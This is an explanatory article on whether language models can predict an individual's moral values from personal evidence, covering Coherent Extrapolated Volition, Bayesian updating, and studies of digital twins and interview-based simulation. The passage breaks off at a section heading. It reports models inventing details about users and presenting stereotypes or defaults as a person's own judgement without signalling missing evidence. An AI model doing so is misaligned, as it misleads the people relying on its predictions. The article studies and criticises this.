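# Grounding AI predictions of a person's values in that person's own evidence, and abstaining where the evidence does not settle the answer

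## What it means to extrapolate a person's values, and how a model's own views get in

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. Because so much of that text records what people think, they can also estimate what a particular person would think. Researchers use them to fill in survey answers that a respondent never gave, companies build assistants that choose on a user's behalf, and bioethicists have proposed using them to help determine what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Many of these estimates concern a person's values, meaning what that person would judge right, fair or worth the sacrifice.

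Value extrapolation means inferring how a person would judge questions they have not answered, or how they would judge after more information and reflection. It relies on personal evidence, which is anything the person has said, written, chosen or answered that bears on their values. An LLM can produce a fluent answer without any such evidence, but the content then comes from the model's training, from the answer most people give, or from a stereotype of the person's group. Substitution means presenting any of these as the person's own judgement.

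### Three targets

In a hypothetical case, Maria has never told anyone whether she thinks it is right to pay kidney donors, and somebody asks an LLM what she would say.

The simplest thing to predict is the answer Maria would give today, which anyone can check by asking her. But people do not always give the same answer twice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a survey that put the same questions to the same people about four weeks apart. It classed 39% of the variance in individuals' departures from the average answer as noise, meaning the part that changed between the two occasions.

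We can instead try to predict the answer Maria would repeat later. Retest agreement, or how often people give the same answer when asked again, shows how much of an answer is repeatable. It also helps set realistic expectations for accuracy, since no method can predict the part of an answer that varies at random.

Maria's considered judgement is the one she would hold after relevant information and reflection. It can differ from both the answer she gives today and the answer she repeats over time. She might say today that paying donors is wrong, say so again next month, and still change her mind after talking to people on a transplant waiting list and reading about how paid donors fare afterwards. Predictions of her considered judgement are much harder to check, because someone would have to give her the information and time to reflect, and the result could still depend on which information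 they chose. A high score on predicting the answers people give today, or the answers they repeat, is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict their considered judgements.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea of a considered judgement to the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick discussed the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every option. Later philosophers turned this into "ideal advisor" theories, on which something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of them would advise them to pursue it.

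The idea of using a person's extrapolated values as a target for AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He proposes a procedure for deciding what a superintelligent machine should try to achieve, instead of a list of goals. In his opening example, a man called Fred chooses between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

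The full proposal corrects for more than missing facts. The machine should work out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster", since another week of thought might show someone an easier way to get what they are after. It should also work out what they would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The machine should also model people developing together, because nobody forms values alone. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

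Yudkowsky wrote about humankind as a whole. Predicting one person's considered judgement needs only the individual part, which crazy88 and their co-author call "Personal CEV". They point out that ideal advisor theories try to define what is good for someone, so they must give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a way of finding out what that is, and it can be useful even with some error.

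Three measures from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also apply to a single person. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated person's choice is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky thought that humans helping a friend should stop where the friend would readily agree, and that among humans "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" ends the matter. His rule for the machine was that when spread and muddle grow too large, it "does not guess", and either leaves the problem pending for a programmer or shuts down safely.

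*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the proposal for implying that moral disagreements all come down to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would reject. That criticism is much weaker when only one person's values are at issue and nobody has to agree. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, raises an objection that is harder to answer. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, friendship and meaningful work and cares intensely about the environment. Better information and more reflection could turn Greenie into a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or a violent eco-terrorist. Each would be an idealised version of Greenie, and some would find the others repulsive. Horne's solution is that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self has authority. If that is right, a machine that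 picks one ideal self and reports that self's verdict as Greenie's considered judgement has made a choice that belonged to Greenie.

### How a prediction forms

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how evidence ought to change a prediction. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Let A be "Maria thinks paying donors is wrong" and B be "Maria thinks it is acceptable". Then:

odds of A to B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if A ÷ probability of the evidence if B)

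The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the model's training gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, or a probability of 80%, before anyone tells it about Maria.

Now suppose the model is given a profile saying that Maria is 41, has two children, keeps a garden, gives to a food bank and cares about fairness. If people who accept payment and people who reject it are equally likely to have such a profile, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The model still gives 80% for A, as it did before it saw the profile. But its written answer may well mention Maria's children and her concern for fairness, which makes the estimate look as if it were based on knowledge of Maria.

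Suppose instead that the model receives a letter in which Maria argued that adults should be free to sell their blood plasma, and that someone who holds B is ten times as likely to write such a letter as someone who holds A. The odds of A against B become 4 × 1/10, or 0.4 to 1, and the probability of A falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, about 29%.

| Evidence about Maria | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
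| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Equally likely under A and B | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 times likelier under B | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times likelier under B | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| 36 times likelier under B | 1 to 9 | 10% |

If Maria agrees with the starting odds, the model predicts her view correctly without any evidence. But if she disagrees, the burden of proof is on her, and she must supply evidence four times likelier under B than under A just to bring the prediction to 50%. From even starting odds, the same letter would have cut the probability of A to 9%.

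When there is little evidence about a person, it is reasonable to take starting odds from what people in general think. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that does this openly, starting from patterns of preference in a population and updating on each user's own answers. An LLM's starting odds are less transparent. They come from its training text and any further training by its developers, and the person affected usually cannot see how they are tilted. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mostly English training text can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated populations.

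Training also shapes the likelihood ratio, and this effect is easier to miss. The model has to judge how strongly a fact about Maria bears on the question, and it can treat facts about her group as stronger evidence than they are. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites earlier research which found that descriptions of a person's social background shift a model's moral decisions substantially more than the same attributes shift real people's decisions.

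LLMs do not necessarily follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on inferring a traveller's hidden preferences from a few choices between flights. The main model performed close to chance until it had special training. The worked example is a standard for judging predictions, and a model's actual predictions can fall short of it by ignoring good evidence as well as by giving bad evidence too much weight.

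### Three stand-ins for the person

When the evidence about a person does not determine a prediction, a model tends to rely on one of three substitutes. They often give the same answer, so they are hard to tell apart, but they come from different sources and cause errors for different people.

The average answer is what people in general say. If 80 people in 100 think paying donors is wrong, a program that returns "wrong" for everybody is correct 80% of the time without using any information about them. Researchers call this the majority baseline, which predicts for every person the answer most other people gave. On rating scales, the equivalent is to predict the mean, which produces small errors wherever opinions cluster. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the mean answer of other people predicted individuals better than an LLM did.

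The model default is the answer a model gives when told nothing about the person. It scores well when the people in the test resemble the people whose opinions shaped the model, because it then matches the average answer. It can also score well by being too uniform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which larger models matched people's overall preferences in dilemmas for self-driving cars, but held those preferences almost without exception, while people's responses were more graded. This uniformity can raise accuracy. If people split 80 to 20, always giving the majority answer is right 80% of the time, while answering at random in those proportions is right only 68% of the time. The same default does badly among people whose majority leans the other way.

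A group stereotype is an answer attributed to someone because of their age, sex, religion, politics or nationality. Predicting from a stereotype can be more accurate than predicting from the overall average. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 70% of one accept payment while 70% of the other reject it. Predicting from the overall split is 50% accurate, and predicting from group membership is 70% accurate. But every member of a group gets the same prediction, so the errors all fall on people who disagree with their group's majority. The example also assumes that the model knows what each group's majority thinks. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four LLMs with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models could misrepresent what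 members of a group think and understate how much they differ from one another. A person's earlier opinions are in principle a better basis for prediction, because they can differ between two members of the same group. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that combining demographic facts with earlier opinions usually gave the best predictions, so demographic facts have some legitimate use as a starting point.

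Models also invent details that no stereotype supports. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user went beyond the evidence, and most of those were outright fabrications. The claims were more about lifestyle and personality than moral views, but a model could invent a person's moral views in the same way.

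### More evidence, and declining to answer

One remedy is to collect more and better personal evidence, which a developer can use in two main ways. Conditioning puts the evidence in the model's input without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, here on data from the person or from other people. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, proposed fine-tuning a model on one person's reflections, conversations and past decisions so that it could advise them in line with their own changing values. They had not built or tested such a system.

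More evidence alone is not enough. Five hundred facts that are equally likely under A and B leave Maria at 80%, where she started. A record that is highly relevant to kidneys may be irrelevant to the next question, and people can ask about far more situations than anyone has written about. A model may also fail to use the evidence it has. And if Horne is right about Greenie, even a complete record of her present values could fail to settle what her considered judgement would be.

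The other remedy is abstention, which means declining to attribute a judgement to the person. It has to be considered together with coverage, the share of questions that a system answers, because a system that declines every question never misattributes a judgement but is useless. Abstention also does not settle what to do when somebody must decide anyway, as a doctor may have to for an unconscious patient.

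The rule for when to abstain needs care as well. An obvious one is to answer whenever the model's probability passes some threshold, say 75%. Applied to Maria, that rule goes wrong in both cases. With the uninformative profile it attributes A to her at 80%, on the strength of the model default alone. With her letter about plasma, the probability of B is 71%, and so the system declines just when it has learned something about her. A better rule has to look at what the personal evidence contributes, and ask whether the question is settled, meaning that every reading of her values that fits her evidence gives the same answer. Otherwise the question is underdetermined. (A later section gives the formal test.)

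Leaving that decision to the model is risky. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes could not answer. When someone's ranking of single items did not determine which of two bundles they would prefer, the models nearly always favoured the bundle with the top-ranked item, and seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Adding a "not enough information" option helped one model recognise unanswerable questions of another type, but led a different model to choose that option for questions the lists did answer.

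Each remedy therefore depends on the other. A system that abstains properly will have very little to say about Maria unless it has relevant evidence, and a system that never abstains will keep answering even when her evidence doesn't settle the question. If she is available, abstaining can also lead to better evidence, because a question the system can't settle is a good one to ask her.

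## Measuring whether a prediction follows the person

To check whether a model uses personal evidence, researchers hide some of each person's known answers and have the model predict them from the rest. They usually score the predictions by accuracy, or how close they come to the real answers. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the individuals, because a prediction can be right for reasons unrelated to the person.

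### How one answer for everybody can score well

Suppose four people rate how wrong three things are, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (completely wrong). The numbers are invented.

| | Breaking a promise for money | Paying kidney donors | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Ben | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Chloe | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Dev | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 90 | 60 | 20 |

Program A uses no information about these people and predicts the average answer for everyone. It misses each answer by exactly 10 points, so it scores 90 if accuracy is 100 minus the average error. It also does well on correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Maria condemns broken promises most and meat-eating least, and so does the average person, so A's three predictions correlate with her answers at 0.99. The correlation is at least 0.95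 for all four people.

Program B predicts exactly how each person differs from the average, but its estimate of the average is poor. Its predictions for everyone are 15 points too low on promises and 15 points too high on donors and meat, so for Maria it predicts 85, 65 and 25. B scores 85, which is lower than A's score, even though B's predictions distinguish all four people and A's distinguish none of them.

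Suppose we give Maria's predictions to Ben and Ben's to Maria, and swap Chloe's with Dev's. A still scores 90 because its predictions were the same for everyone, but B drops to about 82 because its predictions now describe the wrong people.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

A fair test starts with the majority baseline, or the mean answer on a rating scale. Researchers should calculate this baseline only from other people's answers, so the person's own answer doesn't leak into it. They should also run the same model without personal evidence to get the model default. If the score barely rises when they add the evidence, the evidence contributed little.

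The score may also rise without the model predicting individual views, since a profile that mentions Spain may only help it guess what Spaniards think on average. Shuffling the predictions among Spaniards would show whether the model had learned anything more than that. Researchers should also compare the model's score with retest agreement, because people don't always repeat their own earlier answers.

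Few studies have made all these comparisons. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using LLMs in place of human respondents, 52 of which used such predictions. Only six of the 52 compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the mean answer would have predicted those answers.

The team then made the comparison themselves in four public datasets, using predictions from the original researchers' models. One dataset comes from tests of "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, and another from Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans.

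| Dataset | LLM accuracy | Accuracy of the mean answer | Individual variation the LLM captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

For the last column, the researchers subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, which left only the differences between people. They then squared the correlation between the adjusted answers and the adjusted predictions. Program A would score 0% on this measure, and Program B would score far higher.

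The LLMs' predictions did contain some information about the individuals. When the team randomly reassigned the predictions in the digital-twin studies to other participants 10,000 times, the 4.4% figure fell to 0.036% or less every time. But there was little of this information. The predicted averages were also off by 8.6 points out of 100 on a typical question, so the predictions did worse than a predictor that ignored the person completely.

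Reporting accuracy as a share of retest agreement can make the same results look much better than they are. People in the Twin-2K-500 survey reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The LLM's accuracy of 72.7 is 89% of that, but predicting the mean answer for everybody reaches 93% of it, so a high share doesn't show that the predictions follow the person.

The mean answer has one advantage over the LLM because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A new question has no answers to average, so a model that can guess the average is useful, but it is still guessing what people in general think.

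*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality. Its models read people's writing and predicted their questionnaire answers. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or the model's default, even where the average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only on some traits.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

An LLM could miss the differences between people because those differences are mostly random, in which case no method would do much better. To find out, Ahn and colleagues treated each answer as a sum of four parts:

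answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer to the question. The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to lie above or below other people's across all questions. The person-by-item signal is how their answer to this question differs from other people's after accounting for that tendency. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

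Suppose the average rating for paying donors is 60 and Maria gives 35. If we could ask her many times without her remembering her earlier answers, her ratings would average about 40, so 5 points of the difference are noise. She also tends to rate things 4 points higher than other people do. That leaves −24 as her specific reaction to paying donors, since 60 + 4 − 24 − 5 = 35.

Nobody can split a single real answer like this, but two rounds of answers from many people are enough to estimate how large each part is overall. Write S for the stable part of a person's deviation from the item mean, and N₁ and N₂ for the noise on the two occasions. The deviations are then S + N₁ and S + N₂. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the two deviations can only resemble each other because of S, and so:

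correlation between the two deviations = variance of S ÷ (variance of S + variance of N)

For 49 questions in the Twin-2K-500 survey, asked twice, about four weeks apart, this correlation was 0.612, so about 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8 percentage points of that and the person signal only 6.4. At least in this survey, people differ mostly in how they react to particular questions, and a general description of a person is a poor guide to those reactions.

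The LLM recovered about a third of the person signal and only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the model missed was predictable.

The earlier answers didn't recover all of the stable part because they contain noise too, so retest agreement is a reference point and not an upper limit. A single earlier answer predicts 0.612 squared, or about 37%, of the variance in later deviations, while a method that knew the stable part exactly would predict 61%. In principle, a model could predict Maria's next answer better than her last answer does, but the models in these datasets were far from doing so.

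### Richer descriptions and further training

In the digital-twin studies, telling a model more about a person only slightly improved how well it captured differences between individuals. The same model captured 0.10% of the variation between individuals with no description of the person, 2.19% with demographic facts, and 4.44% with a full record of earlier survey answers, which was more than 15 times as long as the demographic description. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in the comparison, did worse than the older GPT-4.1 with the same record. Those two newer models are no longer leading ones, but the results give no sign that a more capable model automatically makes better use of the same evidence.

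More detail can also make estimates worse. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that richer descriptions improved some models' estimates and worsened others', though it looked at differences between groups of people rather than at individuals.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the records lacked the answer by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that gives each recorded fact a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting. It explained 9.0% of the variation in the digital-twin studies and 15.4% in the Twin-2K-500 survey, two to three times as much as the LLM did with the same records.

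The regression had an advantage over the LLM because it had learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. In terms of Bayes' rule, it could measure how strongly each fact bore on the question, while the LLM had to guess. The result suggests that LLMs miss usable evidence in the record. But even 15.4% is only a quarter of the 61.2% that was stable, so much of what distinguishes people was probably also missing from the records, or related to them in ways that a simple regression can't find.

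How much a record helps depends heavily on the question. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the LLM recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance between people. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered signal equal to 0.4% of the variance, although the answers contained almost as much person-by-item signal. A survey record that covers politics and personality has some bearing on a question about tax policy but may have none on an unrelated question.

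Fine-tuning made the spread of predictions more like that of real answers, but it did not make the predictions more accurate about individuals. An LLM's answers tend to cluster too tightly. In the digital-twin studies, the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions on a typical question was 63% of the spread of real answers, and fine-tuning on the participants' earlier survey answers raised it to 93%. But the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%. In the Twin-2K-500 survey, the signal fell from 5.7% to 0.5% after fine-tuning. Spread can improve while this signal falls because spread does not depend on who gave which answer. Randomly shuffling the real answers among participants would preserve the spread exactly but remove any information about the individual.

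A third fine-tuned model, trained on 170 social science experiments, captured 7.6% of the variation in those experiments but 0.7% in 40 others, where an untuned model captured 1.8%. Three attempts are too few to show that fine-tuning must fail. But they do show that a realistic range of answers isn't evidence that a model can predict individuals' answers, and that a developer has to test a fine-tuned model on questions it wasn't trained on.

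### Answering as the typical person would

These results leave unclear how an LLM uses a description when it has one. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, studied this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, a profile of each respondent containing 31 facts: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how strongly they identified with 21 personal values, such as equal treatment or following traditions. The models answered 15 attitude questions as that person, and the researchers compared the answers with the respondent's own.

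The 31 facts accounted for 19% of the variance in people's real answers. The same facts produced variance in the models' answers equal to 62% (Gemini) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the total variance in people's real answers.

Any good predictor would be more predictable than a person. A program that knew only the profile and always made the best guess would give the same answer for everyone with the same profile. Its guesses would differ between profiles only as much as the profile matters, so they would vary by about 19%. The models' answers varied two to three times as much because the models treated the facts in the profile as stronger evidence than they are.

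GPT-5-mini's answers also depended on different facts than people's answers did. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the respondent's country was the best single predictor of real answers. GPT-5-mini relied mostly on how much the person cared about equal treatment, which accounted for 67% of the profile's influence on the model's answers but only 14% of the influence on people's. Many people who value equal treatment oppose redistribution, even though the two seem obviously connected.

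The researchers then estimated the typical answer for each profile by fitting a regression to other respondents' answers. The correlation with this typical answer was 0.59 for Gemini's answers and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's, but only 0.44 for real people's answers, because real people are often untypical. The models' answers had lower correlations with the actual person's answers, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression's correlation with the actual person's answers was 0.44 using the same 31 facts, so the models did not use all the predictive information in the profile.

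Asking the model again doesn't recover the individual differences its predictions miss. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same questions about the same people three times, its answers varied only 12% as much as the variation in real answers that the profile left unexplained. The variation in the model's answers was also random, so the researchers could not have used it to tell which way a particular person departs from the typical answer.

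Suchecki and Florès also tested what happens when important evidence is missing. For each question, they identified the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers, then removed them from 1,000 profiles or marked them "not recorded". This eliminated about half of the variation in answers that came from the profile. Between 53% and 54% of the answers changed, compared with 29.5% when the researchers repeated an identical question. The answers also became more uniform, with the most common option on each question rising from 45% of answers to 55%. The model relied more on the remaining facts, and nothing in its output indicated that it had less information.

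The best guess about a stranger is closer to the average than the best guess about a friend, so more uniform answers are not in themselves a mistake. The danger is that a reader can't tell the two kinds of guess apart. The researchers had instructed the model to return one of the listed options with no explanation, so it had no way to express doubt. The experiment shows that a survey answer alone doesn't show when evidence is missing, but it doesn't establish whether the model would have reported the gap if the instructions had allowed it.

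Both models are small and have been overtaken by newer systems, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic survey respondents, but the findings give little support to using them to stand in for individuals.

### From the person to the group

When a profile contains only demographic facts, the typical answer for it is a group stereotype. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on such stereotypes in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. Using 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, they had seven models answer 55 value questions, first with no information and then with a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

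Profiles raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own in five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 0.58 with no information about the person to 0.61 with a profile. Like Program A, the model scored well mostly by predicting which questions people tend to answer high and which low.

The researchers also checked whether the model's answers for each person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. With answers from real group members in place of the model's, this would happen about half the time. With profiles, it happened for 55% to 83% of people in the five models that showed the effect most clearly, and for 81% with GPT-5.1. To test whether this was coincidence, the researchers randomly reassigned people to groups 10,000 times. In those five models, the pull towards the true group was stronger than chance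 could explain for all six characteristics.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, became less accurate when given profiles. Its predictions still moved towards the group for 69% of people, though the effect was statistically clear for only three of the six characteristics. In both model families that allowed a size comparison, the larger model stereotyped more.

A predictor that knows only six demographic facts can hardly do better than the group's typical answer, so it is reasonable for its predictions to lean somewhat towards that answer. The model misleads when it presents that answer as the individual's, which is substitution. Models also often get the group wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), people's political views explained about 10% of the real variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views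 explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the variation in models' answers.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that LLMs flatten identity groups, making the members of each group too alike. A model can do this and also make the groups too different from each other, for example by giving every conservative one answer and every liberal another.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that conversation is a better source of evidence than a profile. When they replaced the profile with a dialogue about careers or investments, the average share of people whose predicted answers the models shifted towards their group fell from 66% to 44%. This is weaker support than it appears, because another LLM had written the dialogues from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no real information about how a person differed from the group. For most models, the correlation between the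 predictions and the person's own answers fell slightly.

The researchers repeated the test with 80 real conversations, and three of four models again moved away from the group's typical answers. But they measured only the distance from the group, and a model can move away from the group without getting closer to the person.

### What survey answers can show about moral judgement

These tests are better at ruling a system out than at approving it. If shuffling a system's predictions among people leaves its score unchanged, its predictions on those questions capture nothing specific to each person, and the result gives no reason to trust it on harder ones. Passing shows only that the system captures some differences between people on questions like those in the survey.

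Many of those questions have little to do with morality, and moral questions may not all be equally hard. The LLM did best on policy questions. In the US election survey, it captured 21% of the variation in people's political ideology and 19% in their party identification, but only 0.05% in their patriotism. A model might therefore predict Maria's view on a moral issue that divides the political parties, such as immigration, but not whether she would report a friend for tax fraud.

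The European data also suggest that a person's general values are a weak basis for predicting their verdicts on specific questions. All 31 facts together, including the 21 values, explained only about 9% of the variance in real answers about reducing income differences. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, and short ratings measure values crudely. Even so, two people can describe their values in nearly the same way and reach opposite conclusions about what those values require.

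A rating also leaves out the reasons for a judgement. Suppose Maria and Ben both say that paying kidney donors is wrong, Maria because it exploits poor people and Ben because he thinks nobody should sell part of their body. A survey records the same rating for both. If a new scheme paid donors well and accepted only wealthy ones, Maria might approve of it, but Ben would not. Anyone extrapolating their values to the new scheme would need to know their reasons, yet a model could predict every rating in the survey without that information.

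Reflection can even be mistaken for noise. If Maria reads about paid donation in the four weeks between two surveys and changes her mind, the change counts as noise, even though her second answer may be much closer to her considered judgement than her first.

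## Predicting from interviews and survey answers

An interviewer can ask for the reasons behind a rating, while survey answers reveal less but are easier to collect. Several teams have tested whether a model given either kind of evidence can predict a person's other answers. The evidence improved predictions considerably on survey questions, but little or not at all on moral dilemmas and new experiments.

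### From a conversation to a prediction

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of predicting from interviews, reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They revised the paper in 2026, replacing the model GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and removing some test questions.

In 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script of 99 questions, which sociologists had written for another project, about people's life stories, families, work, health, money, politics and religion. After each answer, a language model either moved on to the next question or asked a follow-up. For example, if someone said they had grown up in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, the model might ask which trails they liked. The average interview included 82 follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

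The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes, behaviour and background. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure retest agreement.

To predict someone's answers, the researchers gave the model the full transcript with up to four survey questions and told it to answer as that person would. The model had to pick one of the listed options, so it could not decline to answer.

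A test like this is too easy if the interviewer has already asked the same questions. The researchers therefore compared all 54,694 possible pairs of interview and GSS questions, using a language model and then human checks. They removed 27 of the 177 GSS questions for overlap, including one about whether the person was born in the United States. Keeping them would have raised accuracy from the interview by about three percentage points.

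### How much interviews and survey answers added

The revised paper counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the GSS |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
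| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Retest agreement | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts beat the majority baseline by only about one point, while predictions from the interview beat it by ten. The interview's gain was half the gap between the baseline and retest agreement, and adding survey answers raised the gain to two thirds of it.

The researchers also checked for substitution by comparing predictions with the model default. Predictions from demographic facts matched the model default 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, predictions matched the person 73% of the time and the model default 64%. The combined evidence also moved predictions away from stereotypes, so that they agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction based on the person's demographic group.

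A conventional statistical program trained on 200 participants' answers to each question reached 69.8%, about the same as the language model using the interview. Unlike the language model, the program needed other people's answers to the same question.

A smaller model fine-tuned on participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the test questions did better still, reaching 75.2%. Fine-tuning had weakened individual predictions in the studies that Ahn and colleagues examined. One likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues trained their model on the same questions used in the test.

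After designing the study and collecting the data, three members of the team founded a company that sells AI simulations of human behaviour.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

In the 2024 version of the paper, the model matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. The 85% that journalists and companies often quote from it is the first number divided by the second, not the share of answers the model predicted correctly.

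The 2024 calculation included the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Without them, the same model's score falls to 83%. The newer model scores 88% with the interview alone and 92% with both the interview and survey answers.

These percentages need the same caution as the Twin-2K-500 ones, because giving everyone the most common answer reaches about 75% of retest agreement (59.3 ÷ 79.5). GPT-4o's predictions from demographic facts, which the 2024 paper used as a comparison, did worse, matching 56.2% of answers in the revised test, or 71% of retest agreement. Comparing the interview only with demographics therefore made it look more useful than comparing it with the most common answer would have.

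Exact-match accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence. Suppose one model gives a 55% chance that Maria thinks paying donors is wrong, and another gives 95%. If she thinks it is acceptable, exact-match scoring marks both models wrong. A researcher who asks for probabilities can use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if she thinks paying donors is wrong and 0 if she doesn't. The first model's penalty is 0.55², or about 0.30, and the second's is 0.95², or about 0.90. A model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the probabilities its evidence supports.

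### What the model found in the transcripts

Removing duplicate questions left some answers in the transcripts, because people mention facts in passing. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 transcripts for each person's answers to the 150 remaining GSS questions. About 10% of the answers appeared outright, and the model rated another 31% as inferable with reasonable confidence.

The transcripts covered some subjects much better than others:

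| Type of question | Answer present | Answer present or inferable |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-description | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Some inferences were nearly certain. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. Others were much looser, such as inferring a person's view on the death penalty because they called themselves very liberal. That inference uses the person's own words, but it may be no more than a stereotype of liberals.

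Finding answers in the transcripts does not explain the whole gain from interviews. In an earlier analysis of 59 people with GPT-4o, the researchers dropped the 80 questions whose answers were most likely to appear in the transcripts. Predictions from interviews still reached 79% of retest agreement, compared with 71% for predictions from demographics. But the ten-point gain across the whole survey may not apply equally to moral views, because the interview script set aside more than ten minutes for the person's life story and 80 seconds for what they valued most.

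### Choices with money at stake

The economic games come closer to testing how people act on their values. In one, the participant divides $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone.

Neither interviews nor survey answers reduced the error on these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions missed people's choices by 0.27 on average with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice missed by 0.28, and people's own choices changed by 0.21 between the two occasions.

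The interview contained a little information about who would be more generous. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.11 when the model was given the interview and 0.04 when it was given demographics. But people's own choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44, so the model missed most of what was stable in them. The researchers found any basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

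The fine-tuned model had the lowest error, 0.24, but like Program A it achieved this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

### Twenty-five dilemmas

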